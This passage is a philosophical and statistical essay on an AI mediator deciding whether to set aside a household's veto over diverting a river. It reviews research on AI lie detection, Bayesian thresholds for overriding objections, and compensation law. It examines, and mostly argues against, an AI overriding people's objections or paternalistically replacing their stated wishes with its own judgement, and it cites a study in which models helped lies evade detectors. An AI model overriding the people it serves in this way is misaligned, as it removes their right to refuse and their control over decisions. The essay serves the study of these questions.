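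Rawls criticises an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they must divide up the evenings. Matthew prefers the horrible noise of both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten Luke with the noise more easily than Luke can threaten him, and on Braithwaite's analysis a fair division gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls points out that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same analysis would let him play as often as he liked. He concludes that the analysis is flawed because it lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

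Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, and he hasn't lied about that. Similarly, a household that can easily do without a deal has an advantage over neighbours who badly need the water. If it is unfair for the household to take 80, it is unfair whether the household got it by lying or by waiting.

Rawls's argument bears more directly on the valley's rules than on any one household's behaviour. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) cites a later passage in which Rawls rules out historical bargaining advantages when people agree on principles for their society's basic institutions. Someone could accept this, and think it foolish to adopt a rule that rewards holdouts, without blaming a household that holds out under one.

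The philosopher David Gauthier is more sympathetic to bargaining, because he tries to derive morality from agreements that self-interested people would make. But in *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) also restricts where bargaining may start. People must start from a position that they haven't improved by making others worse off. He rejects Buchanan's view that bargaining should start from whatever people would have without cooperating, and the economist John Harsanyi's view that it should start from the threat point, where the parties would end up if they carried out their threats. Gauthier argues that if someone seizes the products of your labour and then proposes a deal, you may be forced to accept it, but you won't comply voluntarily.

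*Unanimity* (Amadae, 2015) quotes a similar prediction by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. He argues that a bargain based on threat advantage doesn't reflect real consensus, and that those who feel exploited will try to undermine it. Nine neighbours who paid 89 and later learned that the household stood to lose only 20 would have little reason to respect the agreement, even though they had agreed to the diversion unanimously.

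### Refusing a benefit and threatening a harm

Gauthier's restriction applies to making people worse off. It doesn't require anyone to make them better off, as *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains. A household that refuses to let the river move leaves its neighbours with the water they already have. If it threatened to foul their water unless they paid, it would be threatening to harm them, and its right to refuse the move wouldn't justify that.

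Telling a refusal from a threat requires a baseline. Gauthier's is what the neighbours could expect if the household weren't there. Taken literally, this baseline makes the tenth household's refusal look like a harm, because without that household the other nine would divert the river and gain 90. Oddly, it also makes every landowner's refusal to sell look like a harm. To avoid that result, the baseline has to include whatever already belongs to the household. Gauthier does give each person a sphere of exclusive control, but people who disagree about who owns the water will also disagree about who is harming whom.

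He also allows people to make others worse off when they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Even if the household's refusal counts as a harm, this exception lets it hold out for at least 20, but not turn down 27 in the hope of getting 80.

A unanimity rule takes the status quo as its baseline, so continuing to harm others can look like merely refusing a proposal. Suppose the tenth household runs a tannery that pollutes the river, and the AI proposes a clean-up. By objecting, the household only keeps things as they are, but it is asking its neighbours to pay for relief from damage it causes. If it also exaggerates the cost of the clean-up, the result is close to extortion. In this case, Rawls's demand for a morally acceptable starting point counts against the veto itself.

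### What the veto protects, and who holds it

The power argument is strongest when someone refuses something that would be done to their own body. Suppose an AI proposes a medical trial that needs ten particular people, and one of them refuses, saying she is terrified of needles when she just doesn't feel like taking part. Her lie makes no difference, because any reluctance is enough to settle what happens to her own body. The AI doesn't need to know how afraid she really is.

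The right to refuse is somewhat weaker for a home, since compulsory purchase laws treat an owner's refusal as weighty but not final. The size of the loss affects how much the owner should receive, so an AI that corrects an inflated figure changes the payment. But if the AI sets aside the refusal itself, it turns a veto into something more like a right to compensation.

The testimony argument is strongest when the veto protects only a share of a windfall. Suppose the AI finds a way to run an existing dam that yields extra water worth 100 without harming anyone, and all ten households must agree on how to share it. The tenth household has a veto so that the others can't cut it out. If it claims that it would lose 200 under the plan and holds out for 60, it is using that protection to take what would otherwise go to its neighbours. An AI that knew this, ignored the claim and gave the household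 an equal share of 10 would not deprive it of anything it had a right to.

The objector's bargaining power also matters. A rich household doesn't need to lie to get 80, because it can name its price and wait for years. A poor household that needs money before winter can't afford to refuse for long, so it has to pretend that it can. Some of Winn and McCarter's sellers also seem to have accepted bad deals because of delay. If an AI penalises exaggeration but tolerates honest stubbornness, it will treat the poor household more harshly than the rich one, even when both ask for the same amount.

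Strudler's defence of bluffing depends on both sides being equally free to protect themselves. They aren't when a family faces a company with lawyers and a capable AI, so the family has a better excuse than the company for overstating its case. The nine neighbours may be poor too, though. A weak household may need to bluff to avoid ending up with 15 or 21, but self-defence doesn't justify taking almost everything its neighbours would gain.

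An AI could weaken this excuse by promising to cover each household's loss and add an equal share of the gain. An honest household would then not lose out, but it could still get more by exaggerating. If a household that would lose 20 claimed 40, and the AI believed it, the apparent gain from the diversion would fall from 70 to 50 and the household would receive 45 instead of 27. To keep its promise fairly, the AI would have to find out what the household would actually lose.

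## How well an AI can tell a sincere objection from a feigned one

To find out what the tenth household would really lose, an AI could study how the household words its objection, check the facts it cites, look at how it behaved in earlier disputes, ask what it has already given up for the river, or build a model that predicts its answers. Researchers have tested the study of wording far more than the other methods, mostly by asking people or computers to sort true statements from lies.

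### What the wording gives away

Most people do little better than guessing. Markowitz and Hancock found that people judged 50% to 53% of statements correctly (*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, 2024).

Computer programs do better after training on examples. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research and pooled the results of 3,653 programs that classify statements as true or false. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Older methods, in which people score statements for features such as sensory detail, reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

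Large language models were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical programs, perhaps because researchers mostly just prompted them. Smaller language models that researchers had trained for the task beat the simple programs by 3.5 points. The review's search for studies ended in March 2025, so it doesn't show how well newer models do.

Even 74.4% accuracy may be an overestimate. Only about 12% of the reports used fully verifiable statements. In the most widely reused collection, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a program could score well just by telling the two sources apart. Accuracy also fell by an average of 4.7 points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset.

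That drop can be much larger. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes a system that judges whether people on video are lying. It was right about 87.8% of courtroom clips, but averaged only 60.1% accuracy on collections left out of its training. Loconte and colleagues note that researchers often infer who lied in court from the court's own decision. A program trained that way may partly learn whom courts disbelieve.

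Suppose 1,000 households object to various projects, 100 of them are bluffing, and a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of each group. It would flag 74 bluffers and 230 sincere households, so about three-quarters of the households it flagged would be sincere. If half the households were bluffing, about a quarter of those flagged would be sincere. The AI therefore needs to know how common bluffing is, and no study has measured that for objections like these.

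### Models that believe too much or too little

Accuracy figures can hide a strong tendency to believe or disbelieve everyone. In Markowitz and Hancock's experiments, people judged 59% to 64% of statements to be true, while early chatbots such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labeled 67% to 99% true.

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified more than 90% of the reviews as truthful. The company's o3, which works through a problem step by step before answering, did so for between 50% and 58%. Its accuracy was 67% when the researchers only asked whether the writer was lying, and 74.5% when they first warned it that the review might be deceptive.

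Other tests found the opposite bias, towards judging people to be lying. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's gemini-1.5-flash. The model called more than three-quarters of the people interviewed on suspicion of cheating liars. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one of the studies it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. People judge one set of interviews correctly more than 70% of the time, but the model's accuracy on that set fell to 15.9% when the mix of liars and honest people was realistic.

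Yet the same model was too trusting when people described their feelings about friends. It believed 71.7% of those statements and judged 57.7% of them correctly, its best result in the 12 studies. An objection to moving the river resembles both an interrogation and a description of feelings, because the household is saying how it feels while answering questions from someone who suspects it of lying. The AI's verdict could therefore depend on whether the exchange reads more like an interrogation or a conversation.

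How well an AI can spot a feigned objection could also depend on what it has learned about lying. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models the core principles of seven theories of deception, one at a time, and asked them to judge 700 statements. The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) were 54.6% accurate overall. Letting them look up relevant passages from the theorists' publications made no real difference.

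The choice of theory did, however, change how many statements the models judged to be true. With truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest, they judged 88.1% true. With the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer checkable details and liars avoid them, the figure was 32.2%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for judging statements when evidence was scarce, but didn't help them tell truth from lies.

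In the valley, whoever chose the theory might largely decide how many objections count as sincere. The verifiability approach looks especially unsuitable there, because a family describing its attachment to a riverbank can give few details that anyone could check.

### Objectors can use AI too

The household may have a language model help write its objection. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and a language model to rewrite statements to fool an automated lie detector. The model was far better than people at making lies pass as truth. People were better at making true statements look like lies, but few objectors would want to do that.

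The people and the model both received feedback from the detector as they worked, so the experiment may exaggerate how easily a household could fool an AI that gives no such feedback. But honest households may also want help with their writing. If households with modest objections and households with grave ones both ask an AI to put their case well, their objections may sound alike, and a household that writes its own may seem less sincere than either.

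### Feelings leave no record

Most of these tests concern whether something happened, such as whether a reviewer stayed at a hotel or made up the visit. About 42% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues examined used fake reviews, and another 16% used accounts of past experiences.

"This would be unbearable to me" is partly a forecast, so someone can say it sincerely and turn out to be wrong. Usually no receipt, recording or witness can show what the speaker believes. Skill at judging one kind of statement also may not carry over to another. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which a program that could detect false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions. They call for more work on opinions and feelings.

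The most relevant evidence comes from a collection of videos in which 80 people each gave a truthful and a false account of their feelings about both a person they liked and a person they disliked. The blogger Philosophy bear (2026) reports in *Lie detection and language models* that current language models can detect the speaker's real feelings with up to 94% accuracy if they have enough information. Markowitz and Levine took some of their 700 statements from the same collection, so their poor overall result may be partly due to how little information the models had.

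The 94% figure is good evidence that an AI can sometimes tell what people feel, and it suggests that an AI might catch feigned opposition. But the experimenters knew which accounts were false only because they had told people when to lie and trusted them to choose someone they really liked or disliked. They also asked only whether a feeling was positive or negative, not how strong it was.

Exaggerated objections are harder to detect. A household that would lose 20 and claims 200 does dislike the plan, and everything it says about the river except the number may be genuine. Almost two-thirds of the reports in Loconte and colleagues' review studied outright fabrication, although many real lies consist of a false detail in a mostly true account.

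To score an AI's estimate of how strongly someone objects, researchers need to know the right answer. In bargaining experiments they can assign it, as Winn and McCarter did with their parcels of land. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) similarly gives each AI negotiator a hidden limit on the price it can accept, and asks the other side to estimate that limit during the talks. A model might become very good at estimating assigned limits without learning to judge how much a real family minds losing a river.

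*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) presents a method for estimating how much each issue matters to negotiators from what they say as well as what they offer. This comes closer to measuring intensity, but the method assumes that negotiators speak sincerely, which excludes the modest household's tactic. The paper leaves bluffing to later research.

The AI wouldn't learn much from its own decisions, either. If it leaves the river alone, it never sees what the household would have lost. If it diverts the river, it can watch how the household copes, but the family may grieve quietly, or complain loudly hoping for compensation. An AI that wrongly dismissed objections about graves could go on doing so for years without finding out.

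### Facts, past conduct and sacrifices

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) explains that researchers infer preferences from choices because preferences usually can't be observed directly. An AI could likewise infer preferences from the household's history, although most of what it might find has more than one explanation.

| What the AI finds | What it suggests | Another explanation |
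|---|---|---|
| The well is safe | The household wouldn't lose its water | It is hiding a private reason and would still lose 200 |
| It opposed a road and then accepted 15 | It often overstates its objections | The road mattered less, or it needed the money |
| It turned down 150 for the same riverbank | It would lose at least 150 | It expected a better offer |
| It spent 60 on a campaign to protect the river | The river matters a great deal to it | It was protecting its bargaining position |

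Facts are most useful for measuring material losses. If the diversion would leave the household without water, the AI can work out what a new supply would cost, but it can't put a price on the family's memories in the same way.

Context can matter more than words. For *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected clips of up to 12 seconds from films and from games in which players deceive one another. In one clip, a woman says she has something to sell, and only the rest of the story shows what she is withholding.

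Bian and colleagues labelled the clips using the full story or game, then showed models only the clips. General-purpose models were right 46% to 59% of the time about whether the speaker's behaviour was consistent with truthful communication. Always answering yes would have been right 56% of the time. Training on other clips raised one model's accuracy from 59% to 73%, but the model still recognised only 16% of the cases in which people told part of the truth and held back the rest. A household that mentions its view of the river but not the ashes is also telling only part of the truth.

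Past conduct is a rougher guide to how strongly someone objects. A family that has bluffed about roads and fences may be bluffing again, but its record doesn't show how much it cares about this riverbank. Earlier sales can also mislead, because a low price may reflect pressure more than indifference, as it probably did for some of Winn and McCarter's sellers.

Sacrifices are stronger evidence because the household had to give something up, particularly if it did so before anyone wanted to move the river. If it paid 60 to protect the riverbank when it had no prospect of being bought out, a true loss of only 20 is hard to believe. But 60 may be very little to a rich family and a year's savings to a poor one, so the same payment can reflect very different depths of feeling. A lack of sacrifices is much weaker evidence, since people rarely need to give anything up for a river that nobody has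 threatened.

### Predicting the person

An AI could also combine all this evidence into a model of the household and use it to make predictions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used the interviews and the participants' answers to some survey questions to predict their answers to others.

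The predictions were right 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and predictions based only on facts such as age, sex and race were right 60.4% of the time, so most of the improvement came from what people said about themselves. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

The method was much less successful at predicting what people did when money was at stake. In five games where participants could share money, trust each other with it or contribute it to a group, the predictions missed their choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone, which would have missed by 0.28. An objection that may earn a payment of 89 looks more like one of these games than like an opinion survey.

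The predicted survey answers also varied less than the real ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted answers to personality questionnaires. Many predictions stayed close to what the models predicted for people in general, and a low average error didn't show that a model had captured what distinguished a particular person. If most families would lose about 20 when a river moves, a model like this may predict about 20 for the grave household as well. The AI would then have a reason to disbelieve the household's honest claim of 200, and that reason would seem specific to the household. This danger is greatest for people with unusual values.

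Some evidence suggests that knowing a person helps. *How large language models separate truth from lies by modeling the user* tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 25 pairs of statements about the life of a user they were already familiar with. Each model picked the true statement in 24 pairs. But the test was very small, and choosing the true member of a pair is easier than judging a statement on its own, as the AI in the valley must do because it hears only one version of the household's story.

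The participants in Park and colleagues' study also had no obvious reason to mislead the interviewer. A household does have a reason if it expects the AI to use its answers when deciding about the river, and false answers would distort the model as well as the objection.

### What better models could change

Tests of AI lie detection have not kept up with new models, and many used GPT-4o, gemini-1.5-flash or older models. Markowitz and Levine tested four models in 2026, of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate, but none was among the strongest available by the end of that year. The 54.6% accuracy they reported is therefore a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

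There are good reasons to expect AIs to get better at this. In Barkett and colleagues' tests, o3 was clearly more accurate than GPT-4.1, and Philosophy bear's result suggests that recent models can learn a lot from fuller information. A strong model could compare the household's objection with years of letters, water records and earlier negotiations. It might notice that the family called the riverbank worthless when it applied for a tax reduction. This would help most with false reasons and feigned opposition, which are more likely to conflict with the household's past words or actions.

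Even a more intelligent AI can't tell a sincere objection from a feigned one if the evidence for both is the same. Suppose one household faces a modest loss and another a grave one, but both say they would lose 200. They have the same kind of well, similar histories and no record of sacrifice. The AI could ask more questions to try to tell them apart, but the household facing the modest loss could use an equally capable model to help it answer.

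Researchers would also struggle to show that a better model was good enough. They can count its mistakes about hotel reviews or assigned prices, which would rule out models that are bad judges of objections. But a model that passed those tests might still misjudge how much people mind, and nobody has a list of households' true losses to check it against. If the AI said it was 95% sure the tenth household was bluffing, the household couldn't find out whether such claims are right 95% of the time or only half the time.

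## What discounting an objection does to the decision

Suppose the AI has judged the tenth household's objection as well as it can, and its judging doesn't change whether or how people object. The AI still has to turn its judgement into a decision about the river.

### How much a flag shows

Suppose 20% of objections are insincere and the AI's detector classifies 74% of each kind correctly, roughly the average that Loconte and colleagues found. Out of 1,000 objections, it flags 148 insincere ones and 208 sincere ones, so about 42% of the 356 flagged objections are insincere. That is about twice the original rate, but a flagged objection is still more likely to be sincere than not.

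Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. There is one insincere objection for every four sincere ones, so the odds that an objection is insincere are 0.25 before the detector flags it. The detector flags 74% of insincere objections and 26% of sincere ones, so a flag is 2.85 times as likely for an insincere objection as for a sincere one. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying 0.25 by 2.85 gives odds of 0.71, which is a probability of 0.71/1.71, or 42%.

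In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies the rule to tools that predict which defendants will be arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. If 3% of defendants will be, a "high-risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time. Published evidence suggests that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores doesn't help. In the valley, rescaling could correct the AI's stated confidence from 74% to 42%, but it wouldn't help the AI distinguish the two kinds of household.

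When insincerity is uncommon, an AI can be right more often by ignoring its detector. If it believed all 1,000 households, it would judge 80% of them correctly, compared with 74% using the detector. Loconte and colleagues report a similar result for datasets in which nine statements in ten were of one kind. The programs averaged 83.6% accuracy, but always guessing the more common kind would have scored 90%. *Detecting Infrequent Deception*, which concerns polygraph screening, concludes that catching rare lies requires far more accuracy than even the tests' strongest supporters claim.

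### When overriding pays

Diverting the river is worth +70 to the valley if the household's loss is modest and −110 if it is grave. Leaving the river alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the loss is modest, diverting is better on average when

70*p* − 110(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means *p* must exceed 110/180, or about 61%. A flag that leaves the chance at 42% doesn't come close, and diverting the river on the strength of it would cost the valley 35 on average. If all 356 flagged households were in the same position as the tenth, overriding them would gain 10,360 from the bluffers and lose 22,880 on the sincere.

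Getting from 20% to 61% takes a likelihood ratio of about 6.3, or 86% accuracy on both kinds of objection. The requirement changes a lot with how common bluffing is:

| Insincere share of all objections | Chance that a flagged objection is insincere, at 74% accuracy | Accuracy needed to justify overriding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 97% |
| 10% | 24% | 93% |
| 20% | 42% | 86% |
| 36% | 62% | 74% |
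| 50% | 74% | 61% |

A detector can also meet the threshold by flagging very few people. Suppose it catches only 30% of bluffers but wrongly flags just 4% of sincere objectors. It misses 140 of the 200 bluffs, but 65% of the objections it flags are insincere, so overriding all the flagged objections would leave the valley slightly better off. An AI that must sometimes override objections should therefore give much more weight to avoiding false accusations than to catching every bluff.

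Even these figures overstate the case for overriding, because they assume that every household that objects insincerely would suffer only a modest loss. The household that lies about its well to keep quiet about the ashes is insincere but would still lose 200. If a quarter of the insincere objections were like that, the chance that a flagged household's loss is modest would fall from 42% to 31%.

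The 61% threshold also depends on how bad a grave loss is. If a sincere household would lose 1,000 instead of 200, the AI would need to be 93% sure the objection was insincere before discounting it. The AI can't look up the size of the loss, since the household's own claim is the main evidence for it.

### Ten sincere objectors

An AI that judges the sincerity of many objections is likely to misjudge at least one. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the chance of at least one false alert among *n* innocent people as 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the chance of a false alert for each person. If an AI hears from ten sincere objectors and has an independent 26% chance of misjudging each one, it has a 95% chance of wrongly judging at least one of them insincere. If the chance of misjudging each objector is only 1%, the chance of at least one such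 mistake is still about 10% for ten objectors and 63% for a hundred.

The damage depends on whether the ten are objecting to the same thing. If each is the only objector to a different project, and the AI overrides everyone it flags, it will wrongly override 2.6 of them on average. If all ten object to one river diversion, the AI will almost certainly insult at least one of them, but it has to dismiss all ten before it can go ahead, and the chance of that is about one in 700,000.

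That protection disappears if the mistakes aren't independent, and a single AI judging ten neighbours may well misread them all for the same reason. In the extreme case, where it is either right about everyone or wrong about everyone, the chance of any false accusation drops from 95% to 26%, but the chance of dismissing all ten sincere objections rises to 26%.

### Softer forms of discounting

An AI that doubts an objection doesn't have to choose between believing it and throwing it out.

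Throwing out an objection judged insincere is usually too harsh even when the judgment is correct, because a household that exaggerates a loss of 20 still loses 20 if the AI diverts the river without paying.

The AI could scale the claim down instead. At a 42% chance of a modest loss, the average of the two possible losses, weighted by probability, is about 125. That is more than the 90 the neighbours would gain, so the river stays. This calculation is equivalent to the 61% bar. A cruder rule, such as cutting every flagged claim by 60%, would reduce the household's claim from 200 to 80 and send the river through its land, although the evidence doesn't support a cut of that size.

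Scaling an objection fits awkwardly with a unanimity rule, because a veto either blocks the diversion or doesn't. Once the AI asks whether 125 is more than 90, it is adding up gains and losses rather than applying a veto.

Asking for more evidence is often better. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) works out when a doctor should withhold treatment, treat at once or run a test first. Doctors should test only when the result could change what they do, and the range of probabilities where that holds depends on how reliable and how risky the test is. Similar limits apply to the decision about the river. With a free check that is 74% accurate, the AI should leave the river alone if the chance of a modest loss is below 36%, because even a flag wouldn't raise that chance above 61%. If the chance is above 82%, the AI would divert the river whatever the check found. A single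 check is worth making only between those two figures.

The flagged household's chance of a modest loss is 42%, which falls in that range. If a second check also flags the objection, the chance rises to 67%, and diverting the river gains about 10 on average. If it doesn't, the chance falls back to 20% and the river stays where it is. Before its result is known, the second check is worth about 5 to the valley, while a check that settled whether the loss is modest would be worth 29.

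These numbers hold only if the second check can go wrong for different reasons from the first. Having the same model reread the same letter doesn't meet that condition. Checking old water bills or past offers for the land would be more useful, though the household may find the search intrusive, and having to prove its grief is itself a loss to the family.

If the AI delays, the valley loses part of the 70 it might gain. Delay is worthwhile if better evidence is coming, or if the household may say more once it trusts the AI. If nothing new is likely to turn up, the AI will face the same decision next year, and by delaying it has in practice accepted the veto without admitting it.

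### From a right to refuse to a right to be paid

The AI could also divert the river and pay the household what it thinks the loss is worth. This would replace the household's right with a different one, even though it looks like a fair compromise.

Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a value set by someone else, even if the holder would have demanded more. A unanimity rule gives every household the protection of a property rule. If the AI diverts the river and pays its own estimate, the household has only the protection of a liability rule.

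Their argument for sometimes making that change starts with the holdout problem. A town might value a tract of land at $10 million when its 1,000 owners value it at $8 million in total, and still fail to buy it because too many owners hold out for a share of the difference. If a public body sets the price, the sale goes ahead.

Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law doesn't treat every right this way. They argue that a thief shouldn't be allowed simply to pay for what he took, because an official price only approximates what the thing was worth to its owner. The thief's willingness to pay that price therefore doesn't show that he values it more. He could also have made an offer beforehand, unlike a careless driver, who can't negotiate with everyone he might hit.

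The AI in the valley knows exactly whom it would affect and can make them an offer, as the thief could. Its best excuse for not relying on an offer is that a holdout may make the negotiation fail, and that excuse is much stronger with 1,000 owners than with a single household whose sincerity it doubts.

Suppose the AI diverts the river and pays the household 27, wrongly believing that its loss is modest. The household can't refuse and ends up 173 worse off. The payment only moves money between neighbours, so the mistaken diversion still costs the valley 110.

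*Just Enough* (Fennell 2013) lists three things that an owner loses when the state takes her home at its market price: any value the home has to her above that price, the chance to bargain for a share of the buyer's gain, and the freedom to choose when to sell. An AI with a perfect estimate of the owner's loss could compensate her for the first and add a share of the gain for the second, but no payment would restore her freedom to choose when to sell.

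Fennell was replying to Brian Lee, who argues that market prices already include a normal amount of attachment, because ordinary sellers won't move unless the price covers it. She answers that people who sell tend to be those who mind least. In her example, two people own identical houses, which one values at $200,000 and the other at $300,000, and two buyers would each pay up to $250,000. The buyers bid against each other until the first owner sells for just under $250,000. The second owner doesn't sell, and the price would be the same if she valued her house at $3 million. An AI that learned what rivers are worth from past settlements would similarly undervalue them, because the families who cared most never settled.

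An estimate can also be right on average but wrong for particular people. When the government of West Bengal took farmland in Singur for a car factory, its offers were close to market value overall, according to a household survey in *Land Acquisition and Compensation in Singur* (Ghatak, Mitra and colleagues, 2012). But the land records listed most of the better, multi-crop land as poorer land, so its owners were offered too little and owners of poor land were offered too much. The owners who were offered too little were more likely to refuse. Their refusals were therefore evidence of a mistake in the records, and an official who assumed they were holding out for more money would have missed it.

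Paying extra to be safe can also cause problems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fair Market Value Compensation for Takings is Often too Little* (2026) argues that American owners often receive less than their land is worth to them when the state takes it, but warns that if the state paid too much, people might lobby to have their property taken. It also accepts that the right supplement may be so hard to calculate that paying market value is sometimes the least bad option.

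### What the sums leave out

Diverting the river is usually harder to reverse than leaving it alone, and the 61% bar doesn't account for this. The AI can leave the river alone and ask again next year, but it can't undo flooding the bank where the family scattered the ashes. Suppose that waiting a year would reduce the possible gain by a tenth, or 7, and that by then the AI will know which household it faces. Compared with waiting, acting now comes out 7 ahead if the loss is modest and 110 behind if it is grave, so the AI would have to be 94% sure the loss is modest before going ahead.

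A deeper problem is that, in these sums, a large enough gain to the neighbours can outweigh any loss to the household. Many moral theories include constraints, which forbid some acts even when they would do more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why such theories have trouble with risk. If they forbade every act that might break a constraint, they would forbid driving a friend to the airport, since the drive might kill someone. They could allow acts below some level of risk, but any level seems arbitrary.

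In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a 50% limit on the chance of breaking a moral constraint in the simplest cases. He assumes that breaking a constraint is worse than any ordinary loss and that keeping one is better than any ordinary gain. Once the chance of breaking it reaches 50%, the safe act is at least as likely as the risky one to turn out well, however high the standard for "well". Overriding the flagged household fails this test because there is a 58% chance that its objection is sincere. But Tarsney treats 50% as a minimum and admits that it looks far too lax for serious wrongs, such as punishing someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. The 61% bar would let the AI go ahead with a 39% chance of imposing a grave loss.

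Errors also accumulate under limits like these. The encyclopedia discusses a case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which shooting either of two skiers to prevent an avalanche carries an acceptable risk of killing an innocent person, but shooting both does not. An AI that overrides objections only when it is 95% sure they are insincere could defend each decision, yet after 14 independent decisions it would more likely than not have overridden at least one sincere objection. Some philosophers reply that the AI should keep the risk to each person below the limit and not add up risks across people. This rule doesn't help a household that the AI overrides 14 times. It also favours exposing a great many people to a risk just under the limit over exposing one person to a risk just above it.

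This assumes that the veto exists to prevent grave losses, in which case stronger evidence of a bluff makes it easier to justify overriding the veto. If the veto instead protects the household's right to refuse, the AI breaks the rule whenever it diverts the river over the household's objection, whether it is 61% or 99% sure that the household is bluffing.

People deliberately adopt rules like this. Calabresi and Melamed compare a bill of rights to Ulysses tying himself to the mast, because both stop people from giving in to a temptation they foresee. When the ten households gave one another a veto, they could foresee that some refusals would harm the valley more than they helped the objector. An AI that calculates a gain of 70 and goes ahead is making the trade-off they ruled out. If it thinks their rule does too much harm, it can propose an exception for cases where it is nearly certain,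 but the tenth household would have to agree to that too.

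## When seeing through a bluff becomes overriding someone's values

So far, the AI has asked only whether the tenth household means what it says. Suppose it now accepts that the family is sincere and really would lose 200, but predicts that in a few years they will hardly think about the riverbank. The AI reasons that they would sign for 27 if they understood this today. It then diverts the river as though they had signed.

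Judging that people don't mean an objection is different from judging that they mean it but wouldn't if they understood. A bluffing household already knows that its figure is false, so an AI that corrects the figure is restoring the household's own view. If the AI discounts a sincere objection because it expects the household to change its mind, it is putting its own judgement in place of the household's. Philosophers call this paternalism when it is done for the household's own good.

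Diverting the river purely for the neighbours' sake would be an open trade-off rather than paternalism, because everyone could see who lost. The AI becomes paternalistic when it adds that the household would be better off, or would agree if it saw things clearly. A unanimity rule gives the AI an incentive to make these claims, because it can then report that nobody really objected.

### From lies to mistakes to values

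An AI that infers people's wishes from their behaviour has to allow for the fact that words and choices don't always match wishes. It might treat an objection as a true wish plus some distortion. The distortion can be a lie, but it can also be a false belief, a passing mood or a conviction the AI doesn't share. In each of these cases the household claims a loss of 200, and the AI might put its "real" loss at 20:

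| What the AI finds | Why it lowers the figure | Would the family agree if told? |
|---|---|---|
| The family wrote to a cousin that it would happily take 27 | It is bluffing | It already knows |
| It fears that its well will dry up, and the well is safe | It has a fact wrong | Probably, after seeing a survey |
| It is grieving for a child, and grief usually eases | It will feel differently later | Perhaps in a few years, but not now |
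| It believes that the dead should lie undisturbed | It would think differently if it reasoned as the AI does | Perhaps never |

Only the family that wrote to its cousin is insincere. But if the AI keeps only its estimate of 20, it will treat all four families alike. Each step also looks like a small extension of the last. If the AI needn't respect a false figure, it is hard to see why it should respect one that rests on a false belief, and then one that rests on a feeling that will pass.

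The AI can slow this slide by recording why it lowered the figure and explaining its reasons to the family. Yudkowsky's concept of distance is useful here. It measures how hard it would be to explain someone's predicted wish to the person they are now. In his simplest case, a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. The distance is short because he would readily agree that he wants box B. At a medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance, he would find his predicted wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's rule that a friend's continued disagreement settles the matter allows only short-distance predictions.

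The safe well is a short-distance case, and the AI doesn't need to extrapolate. It can show the family the survey and ask again. If they still refuse, either they don't trust the survey or the well was never their main reason. The belief about the dead is at least a medium-distance case. But asking again is a weaker safeguard if the AI is very persuasive, because it might get all four families to agree.

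### Is there a real self behind the refusal?

Isaiah Berlin described this danger in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Once people divide a person into a "real", rational self and an everyday self full of confused desires, a ruler can ignore what the person actually wants and claim to act for the real self. Berlin objected to the claim that people coerced for their own good have willed it deep down, and so aren't being coerced. He didn't think such coercion was always wrong. By his standard, an AI that told the grieving family "we are overriding you, and we think you will be glad" would at least be honest about what it was doing.

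John Harsanyi gives the best-known case for looking past what people say they want. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind well suited to rational choice. He thought social decisions should rest on true preferences. An example from Arbital shows the appeal of this view. If a friend asks for orange juice and the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, giving it to them because they asked for it doesn't help them.

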